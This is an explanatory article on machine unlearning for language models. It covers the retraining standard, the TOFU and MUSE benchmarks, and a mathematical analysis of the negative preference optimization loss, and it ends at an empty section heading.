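# The limits of negative preference optimization, and whether approximate unlearning can match retraining

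## Unlearning, the retrained model and how closeness is measured

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of particular training data from a trained machine-learning model. This is difficult for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because training spreads what they learn from a document across billions of numerical weights, mixed with what they learn from everything else, so an engineer can't look it up and erase it. Retraining without the document would solve the problem, but few developers will pay for it. Researchers have therefore proposed many cheaper methods that adjust the finished model. One of these, negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024, trains the model a little further to make the unwanted text less probable. Researchers usually judge such methods by comparing the results with the model that retraining would have produced.

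### Why people want data removed

The first motive for unlearning was privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the erasure of their personal data. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that this may be technically complex for AI models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish regulator. *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists the remedies regulators can impose when a developer has processed data unlawfully. These range from fines to erasing the whole training dataset or the model itself, and a regulator may consider the possibility of retraining.

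Copyright holders want something similar. Authors have sued OpenAI and Meta over books in training data, and musicians are raising the same question about their recordings. AI firms tell them that a trained model can unlearn a song, but Houghton (2026) is somewhat skeptical of this claim in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*. A third group wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon, wherever in the training data it came from.

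Retraining is a good way to handle a deletion request when the model is small, but a large language model costs millions of dollars to train, and requests keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait and handle both in one retraining run. Sometimes the developer cannot retrain even with enough money, because it no longer has the original training pipeline or good records of where the data came from.

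### Exact and approximate unlearning

The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, or a sample used in its place. The *retrained model* is the model that results from running the same training procedure without the forget set.

Retraining twice on the same data with different random seeds gives slightly different models, because the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Retraining therefore defines a probability distribution over models rather than a single model, and formal definitions of unlearning compare distributions. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines *exact unlearning* as producing models with the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set.

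*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model. Retraining only part of it takes planning. In SISA, the developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, saves checkpoints during training and combines the models' predictions. To handle a deletion request, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the data, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model saw that data. If the forget set has examples in every shard, every model needs retraining and SISA loses its advantage. The combined model may also perform worse than an ordinary one even before any deletion. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for large language models.

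*Approximate unlearning* settles for a distribution close to that of retraining, reached at much lower cost. How close is close enough? The most common formal answer borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

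$$\Pr(A(D \setminus F) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(U(A(D), F, D) \in R) + \delta$$

$$\Pr(U(A(D), F, D) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(A(D \setminus F) \in R) + \delta$$

The definition requires that, for any property a model might have, the chance that an unlearned model has it and the chance that a retrained model has it agree up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Suppose the property is being able to complete the first line of a certain song, and 10% of retrained models can do it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the share of unlearned models that can do it has to lie between about 8% and 12%. A share of zero would violate the definition, as would a share of 50%. A method can therefore over-unlearn as well as under-unlearn, which is easy to overlook because the word "forgetting" suggests that more is always better.

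Exact unlearning is the case where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. For other values there is a helpful reading in terms of a guessing game, which Triantafillou and colleagues use in their 2024 paper. Someone hands an observer one model, and the observer has to say whether it came from retraining or from unlearning. The definition puts a floor under the observer's mistakes, however much computing power the observer has:

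$$\text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \text{FNR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here FPR and FNR are the rates of the two kinds of wrong guess. If $\delta = 0$ and an observer makes both mistakes equally often, the lowest possible error rate is 50% at $\varepsilon = 0$, about 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$, and under 5% at $\varepsilon = 3$, where the guarantee is weak.

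Some stricter versions of the definition require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every forget set. The 2024 paper by Triantafillou and colleagues fixes one dataset and one forget set, which is a weaker requirement and better suited to experiments. Yoon and colleagues allow other measures of distance, including distances between models' behaviour on some set of prompts, as long as the comparison is with retraining. Proofs that a method satisfies the definition exist mostly for simpler models or for specially altered training. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that most current work checks closeness by experiment.

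### Untraining and unlearning

A retrained model may contain a good deal of information about the forget set. This follows from the definition, but it still surprises people. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) think the surprise arises because "unlearning" is used for two different goals, and they propose a separate term for each. *Untraining* undoes the effect of training on particular examples, while *unlearning* removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate.

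They illustrate the difference with a training set of simple shapes, in which the forget set is two circles and a star. The original model classifies every shape correctly. After perfect untraining, it matches a model that never saw those three shapes. Such a model still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain in the training set, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", the model instead fails on all circles and stars, including those outside the forget set, and does well on the other shapes.

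Memorisation separates the circles from the star, and the paper uses Vitaly Feldman's definition of it. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model gets it right when it is in the training data, minus the probability when it is left out. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, since no model would give that label without having seen it. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero. If every example in the forget set scores near zero and has little effect on how the model treats other examples, the ideal untraining procedure does nothing, because the original model already behaves as the retrained one would.

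Unlearning in their sense uses a different reference, a model retrained without *any* training example of the concept, even though the person making the request can supply only some of them. The procedure therefore has to generalise from the supplied examples to the rest. When the forget set contains every example of the concept, the two tasks are the same.

Yoon and colleagues, writing in the same year, draw a similar distinction but assign the words the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and would use other names, such as suppression or editing, for attempts to control what a model says about a topic. They class NPO as suppression because lowering the probability of certain outputs does not in general guarantee a match with retraining. The naming dispute is unlikely to end soon, and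 most researchers still use "unlearning" for everything. The two papers agree, however, that a claim to have deleted data must be tested against the retrained model, and that a model's refusal to answer is poor evidence of deletion.

Yoon and colleagues add a hypothetical case in which the standard requires removing a skill the developer would like to keep. A developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces taken from a competitor without permission, the model gets better at mathematics in general, and the developer is then ordered to delete the traces. If the model merely stops reproducing them, it keeps the benefit. A retrained model would lack whatever part of the skill came from the traces, so a properly unlearned model must lose that part too.

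### Objections to the standard

Not everyone accepts the retrained model as the standard to match. One objection is that nobody can compare anything with a retrained model that nobody can afford to produce. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal does not change because it is hard to check, and that researchers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retraining experiment or the last checkpoint before the disputed data was added, provided they say what they used. That seems right as a matter of terminology, but the developer of a very large model still has no direct way to know how well a deletion worked.

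A more serious complaint is that the retrained model may not be what the person asking for deletion wants. If the same fact appears elsewhere in the training data, as a duplicate, a paraphrase or in an independent source, the retrained model will still state it. Someone who wanted the fact itself to disappear has in effect asked for the model to unlearn a concept. A retrained model may also invent a false answer where it lacks the true one, and if the question is about someone's life, the false answer could be worse for them than the true one.

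*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the standard definition is stricter than some simple cases need, because it protects against the most knowledgeable attacker imaginable. It proposes defining the guarantee by what an attacker could find in the system after a deletion. This would make deletion more efficient for algorithms that rely on only a small part of their data. It would help less with a large language model, whose weights carry traces of nearly everything in the training set.

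### TOFU

Testing the formal definition directly would require many retrained models, and retraining a large language model even once is very expensive. Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, avoid this expense by repeating only fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small body of text. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on the forget and retain sets together, and another on the retain set alone. This second copy serves as the retrained model. The benchmarks therefore cover only material learned in the last stage of training, while most real deletion requests would concern the vast body of text used in pretraining.

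In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the Task of Fictitious Unlearning around 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors are invented, fine-tuning is a model's only source of information about them. In a first attempt with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, especially 1975, and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "shadows". The final version therefore fixes attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeds the book titles with words from real ones. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models.

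Its central measure is the *truth ratio*, which compares how probable the model finds wrong answers with how probable it finds the right one. For a question $q$, let $\tilde{a}$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of five wrong answers with the same wording apart from the facts. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

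The exponents adjust for the length of each answer in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, so that long answers do not look improbable just because they are long. One question asks what genre the author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased answer gives historical fiction as her primary genre, and a wrong answer uses the same sentence but substitutes romance. A model that has learned about her work gives the first answer far more probability, so its ratio is close to zero. Without that information, a model has little basis for favoring either answer, and its ratio is likely to be nearer one. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data, and a method could make that wording less probable without removing the fact.

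*Forget quality* turns these ratios into a comparison with the retrained model. The experimenter computes the truth ratio for each question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and so obtains two collections of numbers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

where $F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ are the fractions of questions on which the unlearned and the retrained model have a ratio of at most $x$. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the two collections came from the same distribution. A low value means that the test can tell the models apart. A high one means that it failed to, which is weaker than showing that they are the same.

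Maini and colleagues illustrate the scale with models that have not undergone unlearning. When they compared a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all the data with one fine-tuned without the 10% forget set, the p-value on the forget-set questions was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. When they compared Llama-2-7B with the smaller Phi-1.5, both fine-tuned on the same retain set, the p-value on questions about that set was 0.90. The measure evidently depends more on what a model was trained on than on which model it is.

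Maini and colleagues acknowledge a gap between forget quality and the formal definition. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition concerns a distribution over many possible models, whereas forget quality compares two particular models on a single statistic across a distribution of questions. This makes forget quality practical to compute, but it covers much less than the formal condition.

*Model utility* measures whether the model still works. It uses three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set the benchmark computes three scores: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio, flipped so that higher is better. The overlap score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts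 in the same order. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

### MUSE

MUSE, or Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, uses real text and more of it. Its News corpus contains BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain, plus an enlarged forget set of 3.3 million tokens for tests of scale. Its Books corpus has a forget set of 1.1 million tokens, the Harry Potter novels, and a retain set of half a million tokens from a fan-written encyclopedia about them. The separation is hard because the model should forget the novels but keep what the encyclopedia says about the same characters and spells. Lee and colleagues chose starting models that had not seen the text to be forgotten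 or retained. For News they used Llama-2, which was released before the articles were published, and for Books they used a model with no Harry Potter novels in its pretraining data.

Three of the six criteria represent what the data's owner would want. The first is *verbatim memorisation*, or VerbMem. The experimenter gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and scores the overlap between its continuation and the true one. The second, *knowledge memorisation* or KnowMem, scores the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions that GPT-4 wrote about the text. The criteria that matter to the company running the model are all measured by KnowMem on the retain set, which should stay high. Lee and colleagues measure it after one deletion, as the forget set grows, and as deletion requests follow one another.

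The benchmark treats lower as better for both memorisation scores on the forget set, which Yoon and colleagues fairly criticise. The retrained model does not score zero, because some questions have guessable answers and some wrong answers share words with the right ones. Its KnowMem on News is 33.1, against 63.9 for the model that trained on the articles. A method that drives the score to zero has therefore overshot the retrained model. Lee and colleagues print the retrained model's score next to the others, so readers can compare them, but the criterion still treats overshooting as better.

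The remaining owner's criterion, privacy leakage, has the retrained model built into its formula. It rests on a membership inference attack, a technique for guessing whether a model trained on a given text. Models tend to find their training text unusually predictable, and the attack used in MUSE, Min-K% Prob, looks for this in the tokens that the model found least likely. The experimenter runs it on passages from the forget set and on held-out passages of the same kind that the model never saw, and summarises how well it separates them in a number called the AUC. In the convention MUSE uses, the AUC is near 0 when the forget-set passages look much more familiar than the held-out ones, near 0.5 when the two look alike, and near 1 when the forget-set passages look strangely *un*familiar. The score is then

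$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}$$

which Lee and colleagues report as a percentage, counting anything from −5% to 5% as a pass. Large negative values mean under-unlearning, with the forget set still recognisable as training data. Large positive values mean over-unlearning: the model finds the text so improbable that an attacker can infer that someone tried to remove it. Dividing by the retrained model's own AUC, 0.47 on News, corrects for the fact that forget-set and held-out passages may differ a little even to a model that saw neither.

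PrivLeak suits requests to delete particular data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They warn against using membership inference to judge whether a model still has a dangerous concept, since the model can lose every trace of the examples listed for deletion but retain the concept from unlisted ones.

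## What the mathematics of the NPO loss implies

### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Language models learn by gradient descent. For each batch of training text, the training program works out how a small change to each weight would alter the model's prediction error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, runs this procedure in reverse on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent minimises the opposite quantity on the forget set $F$:

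$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent raises the error on the data to be forgotten, in the hope of roughly undoing the training that lowered it. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced NPO, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried gradient ascent on TOFU with 5% of the authors to be forgotten. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell, model utility soon dropped to zero, and the model eventually wrote gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*.

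Part of the explanation is that gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by another 2.3. The push toward lower probability also gets stronger as the probability falls. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$. This slope is 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.999 when $p = 0.001$, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on the tokens it has already made improbable.

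*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse to the same feature, which it writes as a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient. The paper also estimates how each update would affect the loss on other data while a Llama-2-7B model unlearned 5% of TOFU in about 60 steps. The damage to data the model should retain was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and it was worst between steps 20 and 40.

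A developer could avoid the collapse by stopping gradient ascent early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern across tasks for choosing when to stop. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then declined sharply.

### From preference optimisation to NPO

NPO adapts a method for training chatbots on human preferences. The data for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a common training objective: earn a high reward $R(x,y)$ without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.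 Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels in a comparison of two answers. DPO trains the model to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher implied reward than the rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then

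$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho(y_l)}{\rho(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

A deletion request supplies answers to avoid and no preferred alternatives. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat every forget-set answer as a rejected one and drop $\rho(y_w)$ from the formula. The reference model is the model before unlearning. Writing $r$ for the probability ratio raised to the power $\beta$,

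$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log(1 + r)\right], \qquad r = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Wang and colleagues call this step heuristic, with some reason. In DPO the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels between the two answers, but NPO has only one answer, so $Z(x)$ remains. NPO therefore has the form of DPO without its derivation, and has to be justified by how it behaves.

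Its behaviour is easiest to see in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{2r}{1+r}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient-ascent update with each example's gradient multiplied by $2r/(1+r)$, the *adaptive weight*. The weight is 1 when the answer is as probable as it was before unlearning, approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less probable, and rises toward 2 if the answer becomes more probable.

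The weight shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability has a weight of 0.18. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.89, and it reaches 0.1 only when the probability is about $10^{-13}$ of what it was. A long sentence can lose this much through a modest fall in the probability of each token, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities.

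As $\beta$ goes to zero, $r$ goes to 1 for any probability ratio, every weight goes to 1, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss has the same limit, apart from terms that don't depend on the model being trained:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} - \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2\right] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} - \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

NPO's loss can't go below zero, while gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) suggests that this floor should help prevent complete destruction of the model, and the model was not destroyed in its experiments. The floor and the fading weight are the same property, since a curve that levels off must lose its slope. But the loss approaches zero only as the answer's log-probability goes to minus infinity, so the floor alone does not limit how far the model can move.

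### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues prove a result about the speed of this movement in a much simpler model, a logistic classifier that puts an input $x$ in one of two classes with $\pi_\theta(y=1 \mid x) = 1/(1 + e^{-\langle x, \theta \rangle})$. The forget set has $n$ examples, no more than the number of dimensions. The inputs have bounded length and are almost perpendicular to one another: the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by $n$. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then minimises the forget loss, with no retain loss. After $t$ steps, the distance from the starting model, measured by the change in its logits on the forget set, is up to constants

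$$\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \ \text{ for gradient ascent,} \qquad \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\eta t}{n}\right) \ \text{ for NPO.}$$

The logarithm comes from the adaptive weight. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, each example evolves almost independently of the others, so it is enough to follow one. Let $b$ be the amount by which the logit of its correct label has fallen. Gradient ascent lowers the logit by a roughly constant amount per step, so $b$ grows in proportion to $t$. Under NPO each step also carries the weight, which shrinks like $e^{-\beta b}$. Leaving out constants,

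$$\frac{db}{dt} = e^{-\beta b}, \qquad b(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta t)$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and time is measured so that gradient ascent lowers the logit by 1 per unit, NPO lowers it by 6.9 after 10 units, 24 after 100, and 46 after 1,000. The difference between the two methods is small at first, and NPO slows down but never stops lowering the logit. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence may be unavoidable, because the goal of unlearning is to reverse training.

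The theorem concerns distance from the starting model. It involves neither a retain set nor a retrained model, so it does not prove that NPO preserves what the model should keep or ends up close to a retrained model. Zhang and colleagues examined both questions in a small classification experiment with 200 examples to forget, 1,000 to retain and a retrained model for comparison. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent and NPO both came very close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set. On the retain set, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained model, even with a retain loss added, while NPO with a retain loss moved away slowly and then levelled off. Gradient ascent passed close to the retrained model without stopping there, and NPO followed a similar path more slowly.

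### A loss without the retrained model in it

At the first step of unlearning, the model and its reference are identical, so the ratio and the adaptive weight are both 1 for every example, however well the model has memorised it. NPO's first step is therefore a gradient-ascent step, and the protection begins only once probabilities have fallen. In *Simplicity Prevails*, which introduced the SimNPO variant, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most weights were still close to 1 during the first epoch (the first pass through the forget set).

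A more basic difficulty is that the loss is lowest when the forget-set answer has probability zero, whereas the retrained model usually gives that answer some probability, because it can guess or because it learned something relevant from the retain set. Suppose that a model gives a one-word answer a probability of 0.6 before unlearning and that the retrained model would give it 0.06. When NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ brings the probability down to exactly 0.06, the adaptive weight is still 0.89. The push on the answer's logit, which is the weight times $1-p$, is then 0.83, about twice its initial value of 0.40, so further training moves the probability below that of the retrained model.

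The mismatch is worst for ordinary examples, such as the two circles described earlier, which a retrained model still classifies correctly. NPO gives them the full weight of 1. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for a forget set $F$ drawn at random from the training data. To the retrained model such examples are just like test data, so its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on the test set:

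$$\Pr\left(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{F}| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A method that pushes accuracy on the forget set well below test accuracy has therefore moved away from the retrained model. This matters less for TOFU, where the retrained model does have less information about the forgotten authors.

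The reference model is the model before unlearning, so it cannot serve as a target for matching the retrained model. The ratio $r$ measures how far the current model has moved from that starting point, but does not indicate how far it should move. If NPO ends close to the retrained model, this must be due to when training stopped, the retain loss, or luck.

Stopping at the right moment is hard without a retrained model to compare against. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. When they used gradient ascent to make an image classifier forget ten random images, some runs came close to retraining, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Different examples also seem to unlearn at different speeds, so the right moment for one may be wrong for another. NPO makes the result less sensitive to the stopping time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments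 on TOFU, its forget quality plateaued after several epochs. Their learning rate also decayed toward zero, which flattens any curve, though gradient ascent collapsed under the same schedule. However, nothing in the NPO formula makes the plateau lie at the retrained model.

With a retain loss, the developer minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, and training can settle where the gradients of the two terms cancel. That point depends on $\lambda$, on $\beta$ and on how much the forget and retain sets have in common. Zhang and colleagues found that forget quality on the 10% task improved as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 and worsened from 2 to 5. They used a $\lambda$ of 5 to forget half of TOFU and 12 to forget 90% of it. Choosing $\lambda$ by forget quality requires the retrained model, which a developer using unlearning in practice would not have.

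The NPO and retain losses can also balance before the model matches a retrained one. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. On TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this margin averaged −2.0 after NPO and −4.0 in the retrained model, so NPO had not lowered it enough. The margin was too high in 41 of 42 combinations of unlearning method and model size. For NPO, they argue that the push on a token fades roughly as $p^\beta$ while the retain loss keeps supporting wording that the forget and retain sets share, so training settles too early. The measured gap is better evidence for this shortfall than their theorem, which assumes that the retain loss holds the correct tokens' odds above some level and does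 not derive this from the NPO formula.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that gradient ascent can move a model away from the retrained one even with a retain loss. They use a logistic regression that they can solve exactly, in which each example affects only one weight and a larger weight fits it better. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 retain examples and 10 of the 200 forget examples affect one particular weight. With a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, their formulas give this weight a value of 0.536 in the original model and 0.567 after retraining. It rises because these examples make up a larger share of the data after deletion (100 in 1,000) than before (110 in 1,200). Gradient ascent with a retain loss instead settles at 0.352, so the original model was closer to the retrained one. NPO could make the same error because it begins with a gradient-ascent step. The result does not rule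 out every use of the forget set's gradients. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) uses them under the formal definition, for losses with a single minimum.

Deletion may require the model to learn something new. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) presents a toy dataset with two clues to the correct label. One is an easy shortcut that works on all the data. The other is the product of two numbers, which points to the right label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. This second clue cancels out over the full data, so the original model relies on the shortcut and never learns the product. A model retrained without the forget set relies mainly on the product, even if the forget set is an arbitrarily small fraction of the data. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between the two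 clues, but in some settings it takes nearly as long as retraining. The paper did not analyse NPO, but its example counts against the idea that unlearning only has to remove what the model has learned, which is all that the NPO loss rewards.

The adaptive weight is also limited because it depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen and ignores how removing the answer affects the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues found that it tended to favour examples whose removal did little harm elsewhere, but also gave low weights to some examples that could be unlearned effectively without harm. NPO also uses a single weight for the whole answer, so it scales the updates for "the" and "historical fiction" equally. When they computed a separate weight for each token, the model usually lost more of the forget set and kept more of the rest. Yet with Llama-2-7B and 5% of TOFU, this version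 left forget quality, which measures closeness to a retrained model, as low as it had been before unlearning, while ordinary NPO improved it.

### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so lowering the probability of the forgotten answer raises the probability of other tokens. The NPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the forget-set answers. Two models that assign the same probabilities to those answers have the same loss, even if one replaces "historical fiction" with another plausible genre and the other replaces it with a string of commas. To match the retrained model, an unlearned model must also reproduce its distribution over wrong answers.

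The gradient shifts more probability to likely alternatives than to unlikely ones. Suppose the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.7 and two alternatives 0.2 and 0.1. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the logits lowers the answer's logit by 0.3 and raises the other two by 0.2 and 0.1, in proportion to their current probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The leading alternative has grown by 40% and the weaker one by 27%, so repeated steps tend to concentrate probability on the token the model originally ranked second.

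Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this kind of analysis describes a single update and may not hold over a whole training run, especially when the loss includes other terms. But when they used NPO alone on TOFU, they found that at each checkpoint they tested, the next update moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give. Those answers may not resemble the retrained model's, because the original model's second choices also reflect its training on the forget set.

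### Answer length

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and NPO does not divide this sum by the number of tokens. If each of $L$ tokens has lost $\Delta$ nats (units of natural logarithm), then $r = e^{-\beta L \Delta}$. A long answer therefore looks thoroughly forgotten sooner than a short one.

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and every token loses 0.5 nats of log-probability, each token's probability is multiplied by 0.61. A 5-token answer then loses 2.5 nats, so $r = e^{-0.25} = 0.78$ and the adaptive weight is 0.88. A 50-token answer loses 25 nats, so $r = e^{-2.5} = 0.08$ and the weight is 0.15. NPO now weights the gradient on the short answer's tokens almost six times as heavily, even though every token in both answers has become less probable by the same factor. By this reasoning, NPO should unlearn long answers too little.

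The gradient of a log-probability is also a sum over tokens, however, and that works the other way. At the first step both weights are 1, and the long answer contributes ten times as many terms to the update. If the terms are about equal in size and point the same way, the total push is the weight times the number of tokens:

| Fall per token (nats) | Weight, 5 tokens | Weight, 50 tokens | Total push, 5 tokens | Total push, 50 tokens |
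|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 4.7 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

The long answer dominates early updates and contributes almost nothing to later ones. Which effect is larger depends on how long training lasts, how large $\beta$ is and whether the token gradients point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, ten times as many terms would make the sum only about three times as large. The table also assumes that both answers' log-probabilities fall at the same rate per token, but the long answer's may fall faster because its early gradient is larger. The formula implies that length matters, but experiments are needed to show which answers NPO unlearns too little. SimNPO divides the log-probability by the answer's length to reduce the imbalance.

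### From the formula to a large network

Some of these conclusions follow from the loss alone, so they hold for a model of any size. Each example's gradient has a weight of 1 at the first step, the loss is lowest when the forget-set answers have zero probability, and it does not depend on which other outputs gain that probability. Claims about speed and the final state are less secure. The drift theorem assumes that forget-set inputs are almost perpendicular, so that changing the model's response to one hardly affects its responses to the others. TOFU's questions and answers about one author use similar language, and a language model processes them all with the same parameters. Lowering the probability of one answer will therefore often change the probabilities of related answers, an effect the theorem does not include.

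The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, in which halving the gradient halves the step. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and they note that it is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If NPO were the only loss and its adaptive weights on the examples all shrank together, AdamW would cancel much of the slowdown that the theorem describes. With a retain loss present, the shrinking weights would instead let the retain loss dominate the update. Zhang and colleagues still measured much slower drift under NPO than under gradient ascent on TOFU, so some form of the protection survives. It may come from differences in weight between examples, which AdamW does not cancel, but the formula alone is not enough to confirm this.

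## Experiments on answer length, memorisation and the reference model

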